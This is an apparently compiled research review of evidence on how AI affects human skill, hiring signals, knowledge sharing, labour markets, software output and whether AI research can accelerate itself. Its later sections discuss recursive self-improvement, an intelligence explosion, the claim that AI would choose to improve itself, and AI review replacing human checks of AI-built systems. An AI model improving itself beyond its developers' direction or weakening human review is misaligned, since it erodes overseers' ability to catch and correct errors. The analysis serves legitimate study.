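In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Bainbridge argued that the people who supervise an automated plant do it well because they used to run it by hand, but that their successors will not have had that practice. A company could therefore automate, see no ill effects for twenty years, and conclude that automation was safe just as the last people who could take over retired. She proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, if managers found that idea laughable, practise on simulators.

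Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a simulated landing approach by hand, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots did. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school.

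The comparison with short-haul pilots is good evidence that pilots need to practise, but weaker evidence about automation, because short-haul pilots use autopilots too. They land more often, so their advantage may come from making more flights rather than from flying more of each one by hand. The two groups also fly different aircraft, and pilots aren't assigned to the groups at random.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments well, even though many rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. The sample was small,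 and there was no earlier test of the same pilots for comparison. But the result suggests that mental skills may fade sooner than physical ones, which matters because today's AI takes over mostly mental work.

Bainbridge's longer-term prediction has not come true in aviation so far. Most of today's pilots trained after autopilots had become routine, and airline flying is much safer than it was in 1983. Better aircraft explain some of this. Airlines also have to do roughly what she proposed, whereas an office that uses AI to write reports has no such rules. Pilots must pass regular simulator checks, and in 2013 the American regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often.

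### Go players who got better

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a modern Go program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared, whereas their play should have declined if the programs had made them give up thinking for themselves. They also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these were better than new moves in the past.

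Some of the improvement may come from memorising the opening moves that AI recommends, which an AI judge will rate highly. Another study of professional Go, by Choi, Kang and colleagues, found the largest gains early in the game, where memorised moves are most useful. Memorising good moves still makes someone a stronger player, but it is less impressive than understanding them. Players also gained better study tools and more online practice during the same years, though the timing makes AI the most likely cause of the improvement.

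Unlike people in most jobs, Go players study with AI but must compete without it. They learn within hours whether they have won, and a player who let AI do all the thinking in practice would lose tournaments. The students in the Turkish trial also faced a test without AI, but a professional Go player's income depends on every game. A programmer whose employer judges only the finished code has much less reason to practise without AI. Go shows that people can learn a great deal from a machine that plays far better than they do, but perhaps only while somebody still rewards skill without AI.

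Few occupations record every decision as Go does, so researchers often ask people about their abilities instead. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed people at a German campus in three waves over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Participants were less confident that they could prove an answer correct when the problem was harder. They might have been losing the ability to check AI's work, or they might have become more realistic about its mistakes. Accuracy fell from 95 percent on the easiest problem to 48 percent on the hardest, but this reflects the difficulty of the problems, not a loss of skill over time. People joined and left between waves, and no comparison group worked without AI. Confidence is also a poor substitute for a test, since the students in Turkey misjudged how much they had learned.

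### Job applications that no longer identify able workers

Even if experts keep their skills, employers may find those skills harder to recognise. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied this on Freelancer.com, a website where workers bid for small jobs, such as building a web page, by sending the employer a price and a short written proposal. The study covers 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024.

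Before ChatGPT, a proposal that addressed the details of the job was a useful sign of the worker's effort. Writing one took little time, since the average worker spent about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing, but many people didn't bother. Workers who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mostly for how well it fitted the job. Before ChatGPT, proposals with the highest scores won jobs nearly four times as often as the average proposal. In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. By 2024 a high score hardly improved a worker's chance of being hired, and it no longer predicted a good result.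 A clearly better proposal helped a worker as much as cutting her price by $26 before ChatGPT, and by about $15 afterwards.

The average job also attracted 63 applications instead of 29, so employers read a smaller share of them. ChatGPT may also have changed which jobs people posted and how well freelancers could do them. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the months around the tool's launch on the same website. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52 percent, starting in the first month. It weakened for letters written with and without the tool, as expected if employers couldn't tell them apart, and it weakened more among employers who had hired recently. GPT-4 was released a month before the tool, so it is hard to attribute the whole change to the tool, but both are AI that writes letters.

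Galdin and Silbert used a model of the market before ChatGPT to simulate removing written proposals. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth of ability were hired 19 percent less often, and workers in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Able workers tended to charge more, partly because their time was worth more, so they lost out when employers chose mainly on price. Average wages fell by 5 percent. Employers were slightly better off because lower prices more than made up for hiring weaker workers. If that is right, able workers bear most of the loss and employers have little reason to solve the problem.

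Nobody has observed this shift in hiring directly. Galdin and Silbert inferred workers' ability from their bids and the effort they put into applications, rather than testing it. The simulation also assumes that proposals become completely useless, but in reality they kept some value. In the actual data, the share of jobs that employers filled and the share that workers completed barely changed after ChatGPT's release. A large drop in the ability of hired workers should have led to more failed jobs, unless AI also helped the weaker ones finish their work.

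Employers in the real market also had other information, such as workers' reputation scores on the website. Cui and colleagues found that the link between these scores and replies from employers grew by 22 percent. They found no change in overall hiring or wages in the five months after the tool's launch, though that may be too soon to see one. Relying on reputation protects skilled people who already have a record but makes it harder for skilled newcomers to build one. It may also work poorly, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3 percent of the differences in ability.

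The employers in this market lost an easy way to predict quality, but they were still better off than buyers in the market for lemons, because someone who orders a web page can usually see whether the finished page works.

Some effort may still be visible to employers. Most workers sent the tool's text with little or no editing, but Cui and colleagues found that the same worker was more likely to get an offer when she spent more time revising a draft. A typical increase in editing time was associated with an increase in the offer rate equal to about two-thirds of the average rate, though workers may also have spent more time on the jobs that suited them best.

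### The decline of Stack Overflow

Programmers answer each other's questions in public on Stack Overflow, which is the kind of sharing that the knowledge-collapse model describes. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms*, compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 percent relative to these sites.

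The comparison matters because Stack Overflow had been losing questions for years before ChatGPT. Many common questions already had an answer, and newcomers complained that moderators were too strict. From a graph of the decline alone, a reader could wrongly attribute all of it to AI. But the comparison isn't perfect, since the war in Ukraine and other local events could have affected the Russian site at the same time.

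Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced and inexperienced users cut back on posting by similar amounts and that the average quality of posts, judged by users' votes, did not change. This suggests that the site lost more than beginners' questions it had already answered, which would have been little loss of knowledge. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities*, instead found that the decline was concentrated among newer users. They also found no decline in programmers' communities on Reddit, perhaps because people go there for company as well as answers.

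A fall in posts means that programmers are adding less to one public collection, but it isn't evidence that they know less. The old answers are still online, and a programmer who solves her problem with AI may learn as much as she would have from a post. But her solution stays private, so the loss of public knowledge should be greatest for software released after posting fell. If AI and programmers both do worse with new tools than they did with equally well-documented older ones, that would be evidence that shared knowledge is declining.

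## Data on jobs, output and business adoption

A study of one clinic or one website can't show whether AI is changing a whole economy. National data cover the whole economy, but they are also affected by wars, interest rates and immigration rules. Writers on the three futures rarely give figures for the next few years, so the table lists the directions their arguments imply.

| | Superhuman AI | Lost skill | Stalled progress |
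|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Falls for beginners in exposed jobs, then for experienced workers | Falls for beginners, while experienced workers stay in demand | Little lasting change |
| Wages | May rise for years before they fall | Rise for people who still have the skill | Follow their usual trend |
| Labour share | Falls | No clear prediction | Little change because of AI |
| Productivity | Grows much faster than before | Rises on paper, but quality may suffer | Grows at about its usual rate |

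The superhuman AI and deskilling scenarios both begin with firms hiring fewer beginners, so a fall in that hiring could fit either scenario. Rising wages don't rule out superhuman AI, because in Korinek and Suh's 20-year case wages rise slightly before they collapse.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by how far language models could take over their tasks.

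Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations was thus about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89/110 ≈ 0.81). Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the other occupations, and total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9 percent.

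The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025, so it is still growing. Experienced workers in the same occupations have no comparable gap, which counts against explanations that would affect every age group, such as weak demand for software. Firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but those already in these jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. Base pay hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

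Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. One reason for caution is that exposed occupations employ more graduates, so anything that hurt graduates could look like an effect of AI. Among firms observed since 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 points behind the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. Among firms observed since 2021, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which could be due to chance.

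The adjusted figure is better if graduates' jobs are shrinking because the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, since the adjustment then removes a bias. But if the cause is AI replacing knowledge that people learn from books, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. The gap also appears among occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, so education is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

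The gap may also be larger at ADP's clients than nationally. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs was 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. In education, health and public administration, however, employment in the survey grew 25 points *more* in the most exposed jobs. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explains part of the discrepancy. Some young people may also have found work at new, small firms, which are rare in ADP's records.

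### Remote work and the timing of the decline

David Deming, a Harvard economist, thinks remote work is a more likely cause of the decline in junior hiring than AI. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), he points out that the decline began about six months before ChatGPT appeared. Firms may hesitate to hire beginners whom nobody can train in person. OPB also reports a New York Fed analysis, which found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young workers' unemployment.

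Employ America, a research group, makes a similar point about timing by comparing recent graduates with other working-age people. Recent graduates had a higher unemployment rate before the pandemic and again in early 2021, and the gap then grew. In September 2023, only 3.7 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI.

These dates are good evidence that something other than AI started the decline, but weaker evidence about what has happened since. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed early in the pandemic and had lost that gain by November 2022. They have since lost about 17 points more, although the decline should have stopped in November 2022 if it had only been a return to normal.

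Remote work could have continued to hurt beginners during those years. Using online professional profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakened a lot once they accounted for remote work. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same remote-work measure to their own data, the difference only fell from 18 points to 15. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two teams may disagree because they use different data or because they define junior workers differently, one by job seniority and the other by age.

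The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* compares young graduates with young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. Unemployment has risen in both groups over the past three years, so the institute doubts that AI is the main cause. This is a reasonable argument against blaming AI for the whole rise, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Some exposed jobs, such as customer service, don't require a degree. A general slowdown could also have raised unemployment in both groups while AI raised it further in one.

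AI probably explains some of the gap, because employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where they mostly use it to help with their work, young workers' employment held up. Neither remote work nor the lingering effects of the pandemic would obviously produce that pattern. The size of AI's contribution is much less certain, and the 19 percent figure is not an estimate of it.

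### The labour market in late 2026

The American economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026 after gaining 144,000 in October, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). Dow Jones Newswires' *US-Wirtschaft baut Stellen ab* (2026) reports a gain of 3,000 in September, which brings the three-month average to 47,000. That is slightly more than the economy needs. Economists estimate that zero to 40,000 new jobs a month are now enough to keep up with the working-age population, because more people are retiring and fewer are immigrating.

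US unemployment was 4.0 percent, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, and new claims for unemployment benefits had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years. Hourly wages had risen 3.0 percent over the year. These figures don't suggest mass replacement of workers. But unemployment fell partly because the workforce shrank. And a collapse in entry-level hiring would not show up in new claims, because people who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment benefits. The Straits Times describes young Americans as virtually locked out of the labour market, though it gives no figure.

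For now, AI is also creating manual jobs. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that spending on building data centres reached an annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double that of a year earlier. Factories added 101,000 jobs in the first ten months of 2026 after cutting 113,000 in 2025, and construction firms added 95,000, partly because of this boom. Many of these jobs depend on investors still expecting better AI. A stall in AI progress could therefore raise unemployment in the short run, even though it would protect office jobs later.

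### Productivity and the labour share

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since the current business cycle began in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release. That is faster than the 1.5 percent average of 2007 to 2019 but only matches the average since 1947.

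The quarterly figure is higher, at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, but quarterly figures can be revised substantially. In November the bureau raised its estimate for the previous quarter from 1.4 to 2.1 percent.

The labour share was 53.0 percent of business output, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Superhuman AI would push the share down, but 53 percent is still far from the zero it approaches in Restrepo's model. In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the second-quarter share at 52.8 percent, but it must have revised that figure upward since, because 53.0 percent is now the record low.

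The labour share can also fall without automation, whenever firms raise their prices faster than their labour cost per unit of output. This may have happened over the past year. Labour cost per unit rose by 2.4 percent, while the bureau's pay figures imply that consumer prices rose by about 3.5 percent. Consumer prices are only a rough guide to what firms charge, though, and the war in Iran had pushed up the price of petrol.

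### Why much more code means only a little more software

Programming is one of the first fields where AI should raise output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They avoided comparisons with current non-adopters because many of them might be using AI privately.

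The table gives the combined effect of tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage of the work | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to the shared code) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
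| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still have to do to review the code and get it ready for users. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, meaning that extra code is a poor replacement for extra human work at the next stage.

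A made-up example with this elasticity shows how strong the limit can be. Let C be the amount of code and H the human work on it, and suppose that both matter equally:

Output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code (C) and human work (H) both start at 1, output is 1. Raising C to 2.8 while H stays the same increases output only to 1.24, and even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. If C rises to 2.8 and H doubles to 2, output reaches 2.27. Better code-writing AI would therefore add little unless it also reduced the need for human work, for example by producing code that needs less checking.

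More software doesn't necessarily mean more useful software, either. Demirer and colleagues studied four large app marketplaces and found that most had gained more new apps since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits might be larger.

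### A company that set out to double its output

One firm overcame the shortage of reviewers by letting AI do more of the reviewing. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

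Not all of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to coworkers whose use of AI did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI, give average gains of 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the exact effect remains uncertain.

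The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that reviewers commented on fell from 39 to about 21 percent. This resembles the lost-skill future, in which people keep approving work they no longer really check.

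The company has seen little sign of damage so far. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes, and fixes were no more common after AI-written changes. But these crude measures would miss code that works today and is hard to maintain in five years. Merged pull requests also come fairly early in the chain that Demirer and colleagues describe, so doubling them would not necessarily double what customers receive.

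### How widely businesses use AI

Estimates of AI adoption depend on whether researchers count firms or workers. The Census Bureau estimated that 3.7 percent of firms used AI in September 2023, whereas surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite found that nearly half of workers used it by 2025. The different dates explain part of the gap, but firm size can also contribute. If one company with 910 employees adopts AI and nine companies with ten employees each do not, only 10 percent of firms use it, but 91 percent of workers have an employer that does. Employees may also use AI without their employer knowing.

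AI can be widely used without raising output much. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in Science, estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States, but that this raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6 percent. The estimate is probably out of date, because coding agents have spread quickly since.

Adoption can also become expensive. At the company that set out to double its output, monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold over the same months, so the AI cost per pull request rose about twelvefold. The monthly spending is still small next to a developer's salary, but a pull request earns the company nothing until it improves something customers pay for.

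Comparisons between American states give some support to the idea that AI reduces hiring of beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped states by how much people there use Anthropic's Claude. Employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 19 percent in the states with the highest use, and the fall was smallest where use was lowest. However, states with many Claude users probably also have more technology firms and remote work, which may explain some of the difference.

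### Which predictions the data can test

The data rule out widespread job loss from AI so far, at least in the United States. AI is very likely having some effect, though, since developers produce far more code with it. Productivity growth of about 2 percent is consistent with either a lasting stall or a slow start like that of earlier technologies such as electricity.

The shortage of jobs for beginners can't yet be used to distinguish lost skill from the early stages of superhuman AI, because it would occur in both scenarios. The gap may move into older age groups, but that won't help distinguish them, since the people firms didn't hire at 22 are getting older anyway. Pay would be a better test. Someone who was 22 in 2023 will be 32 in 2033, when firms would normally want her as an experienced worker. If too few people her age have learned the job and AI can't do it alone, pay for those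 who have should rise. If AI can also do experienced people's work, their pay should fall behind.

The number of software releases may show sooner whether progress has stalled. If releases stay only slightly above their old level while AI writes more and more code, the case for a stall gets stronger. If releases catch up with the growth in code, the number of faults will matter, because a firm can release more software either by using better AI or by checking less.

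## Whether AI research can speed itself up

Faster coding has so far produced only a little more finished software, but at AI companies it may also speed up the development of better coding tools, because their programmers build AI. In *AI 2027*, this feedback loop takes AI from automated coding to superintelligence within a year. Whether that could happen in reality depends largely on how quickly research gets harder as it advances.

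### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

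"Unquestionably" is too strong, because improvements may get harder to find. The first machine might build a successor that performs twice as well, the successor might manage only a 50 percent improvement, and the third machine less again. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier released in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, and presumably helped Xerox's own staff work a little faster on the next photocopier, but this feedback was far too weak to sustain itself.

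People now call the process recursive self-improvement. According to *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, some writers use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only for AI that improves itself without people. By the first definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening.

Good's argument is about what a machine could do. Many later accounts of AI catastrophe add that the machine would choose to improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that self-improvement is much less likely than these accounts assume. His argument may matter once AI chooses its own projects. For now, companies assign AI to work on AI research, so AI can help speed up that research whether or not it would choose to.

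### When each doubling comes sooner

The number r measures the strength of the loop. It is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a given computer can do. The simplest model assumes that AI does all the research and that the hardware stays fixed.

Each doubling of efficiency then has two effects. Research goes twice as fast, because the same computers can do twice as much of it. But the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. Each doubling therefore takes

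2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before. If r is 1, the two effects cancel out and every doubling takes equally long. If r is 1.5, each doubling needs 1.59 times as much research and takes 0.79 times as long. If r is 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. The table shows both cases when the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling | Time it takes (r = 1.5) | Total time (r = 1.5) | Time it takes (r = 0.7) | Total time (r = 0.7) |
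|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 9.5 months | 22 months | 16 months | 28 months |
| 4th | 6 months | 35 months | 29 months | 79 months |
| 10th | 1.5 months | 52 months | 174 months | 642 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. They take a little over four years in the first case and more than 53 years in the second. In the first case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only about 58 months, or 12 ÷ (1 − 0.794). Efficiency can't become infinite, so something would have to slow the process before then.

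Neither assumption holds today. If people still do part of the research, doubling the AI's efficiency less than doubles the speed of research. If companies keep adding hardware, doublings may not slow down even when r is below 1, because the extra computers can make up for the research getting harder.

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects to the infinite end point for a different reason. The model treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in rounds, because a new AI system can't help with research until it has been trained. If every round takes at least three months, at most 20 fit into five years, and each can add only a finite amount. Ord proves that unlimited growth by a fixed date requires the length of a round to shrink towards zero, which he considers highly unlikely.

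He finds another sequence more plausible. Progress accelerates as AI takes over the research and shortens each round. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress continues at a steady, much faster rate and eventually levels off. This might not be much easier for society to handle. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### Why Restrepo's model has no explosion

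Restrepo extends his model to an economy in which AI can do all scientific work, and finds no explosion. Technology in his extension, Z, grows at the rate

Z^(−β) × research

where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does the research, the amount of research grows in line with compute. If compute grows at rate g, then in the long run

growth of technology = g/β

growth of output = g/β + g

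MacAskill and Moorhouse cite one estimate that β is about 3 for the whole economy. If compute grew by 30 percent a year, technology would then improve by about 10 percent a year and output would grow by about 40 percent. That would be far faster than any country has sustained, but the rate would stay the same from year to year.

What makes the difference is Restrepo's assumption that the compute needed for each kind of research eventually settles at a fixed amount. A discovery in his model helps the economy produce more from the same compute, but it doesn't help a computer do more research. In the feedback model it does. If every doubling of Z also halved the compute that research needed, technology would grow at a rate proportional to

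Z^(1−β) × compute

Growth would then accelerate whenever β was below 1, even with fixed hardware. This is the same as requiring r to be above 1, because r equals 1/β here.

Restrepo also assumes that compute grows at a rate set outside the model. If people spent part of their rising income on more computers, growth could accelerate that way too, even if research never got cheaper.

A fixed compute requirement is a sensible assumption for the very long run, since software can't become infinitely efficient. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that the loop must eventually level off, but they think that point is far away. They estimate, very roughly, that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does. Closing that gap would require nearly 17 doublings of efficiency, which would take less than five years if r were 1.5 and the first doubling took 12 months. An explosion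 could therefore precede Restrepo's steady growth.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that automated AI research would keep accelerating. Their main prediction doesn't depend on this acceleration. They expect a century of technological progress in less than ten years if AI comes to match all human research effort and then keeps growing for another decade.

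One estimate of the research needed for a decade of progress at ten times the usual pace starts from the past century, when research effort grew by about 4 percent a year and technology advanced fairly steadily. Researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, so progress ten times as fast would immediately require about 21.5 times as much effort. Ideas would also get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort would then have to grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4, or about 29-fold over the decade. By the end of the decade, total effort would have to be a little over 600 times today's level.

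Their conservative scenario far exceeds this. It assumes that companies can no longer enlarge their training runs and that there is no feedback loop, but that more efficient AI and more computers to run it on still increase AI's research effort fivefold a year. Over ten years, that effort grows by a factor of about ten million (5¹⁰), which in their model produces more than 300 years' worth of progress.

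The calculation leaves a wide margin for error, but it ignores everything research needs besides thinking. A drug trial still takes years however many AIs analyse the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI would design much better experiments and replace some of them with simulations. They add that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance much faster than other fields. This point defends the prediction but makes it less impressive, because a century's worth of progress, averaged across fields, might include very little in medicine.

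They also concede a more technical point, which they credit to Trammell. Their model assumes that a hundred times as much research effort makes progress about 30 times as fast. If each tenfold increase in effort instead added only a fixed amount to the speed, ten million times as much effort would make progress only slightly more than ten times as fast. Once ideas also got harder to find, the speedup might not reach tenfold. The prediction therefore depends heavily on how much research can be done in parallel, which nobody has measured on anything like this scale.

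### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to AI research. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in more than 90 percent of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts under close direction. Claude doesn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

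Anthropic based the estimate on its internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Outsiders have not checked it, though Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access. The rise from February is more informative than the figure itself, since most flaws in the method would affect both months' estimates.

If the 26 percent of the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude also helps with much of the rest, so the real speed-up could be larger, but Anthropic says it has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

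One reason may be that people have to check what Claude produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. Anthropic could hand more of the reviewing to AI, as the company studied by He and colleagues did. That would remove the constraint, but fewer people would be in a position to notice a mistake in the AI that builds the next system.

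*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects other estimates of the speed-up, which vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a figure of about 4 for its Mythos Preview model. Code merged per Anthropic engineer rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. All three figures suggest that AI's contribution is rising, but the first two are people's own impressions and the third counts code, not finished software.

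A harder test is whether AI can do research that experts would accept. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which AI reruns the analysis behind a published paper and checks the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. But the papers were already published, so the AI systems did not have to choose the questions or be the first to answer them.

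In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Ramez Naam similarly argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that AI's performance on OpenAI's real research tasks has been flat. Two results are a very small sample, and AI could be improving rapidly on easier tasks even if its scores on difficult ones are flat. Still, both pieces suggest that AI is taking over the execution of research faster than it is taking over judgements about what is worth doing and what the results mean.

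Some of the evidence on AI's judgement is positive. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Si and colleagues, which found that AI's research ideas received high ratings compared with those of human researchers. But a promising idea may fail when someone tries it, so ratings are weaker evidence than finished research.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI's improvement could now keep accelerating without any more staff or computers. Unlike the simple model, their calculation allows for people doing part of the research. It combines three estimates:

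- Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. Doubling the effort therefore doubles efficiency, which corresponds to an r of about 1.
- Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what AI models can do.
- Each extra point has made AI research about 9 percent more productive since coding agents appeared, judging by what engineers report.

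If each point makes research 9 percent more productive, seven points make it a little less than twice as productive. They would have to make it three times as productive, or roughly 15 percent more per point, to keep efficiency tripling every year without more staff or computers. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, but they think the loops are getting stronger.

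Better data could easily change this conclusion. Another estimate they cite, which includes every stage of building a model, has efficiency improving tenfold a year. With the other figures unchanged, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent a point, so today's 9 percent would already exceed it. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has grown much faster than threefold a year as a result, r is lower and the threshold higher.

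In a note by two of the paper's authors, METR calls the calculation "very loose" and doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that an explosion has begun, but it gives little reason to think one won't begin next year.

Even if the loop became strong enough, it might not stay that way. Suppose half the compute used to train a model goes to a process AI can improve, and half to one it can't. Making the first process ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45 percent, and no further gain in its efficiency can bring the cut above 50 percent. Progress would surge and then stop until AI could improve the other half too. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts, because AI probably helps most with improvements that are quick to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing a new kind of model.

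AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without improving as fast at other work. AI research could then accelerate sharply while nurses and lawyers were still needed and their jobs changed only slowly, especially if AI lacked good training data for those jobs.

Companies could supply much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents. They also want a randomised trial of how much more research people get done with a better model. Ord wants companies to report how long each round of improvement takes. He warns that measuring the loop's strength over a short period can't show whether an explosion will follow, because the strength may change as AI improves.

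## How AI progress could stall or disappoint

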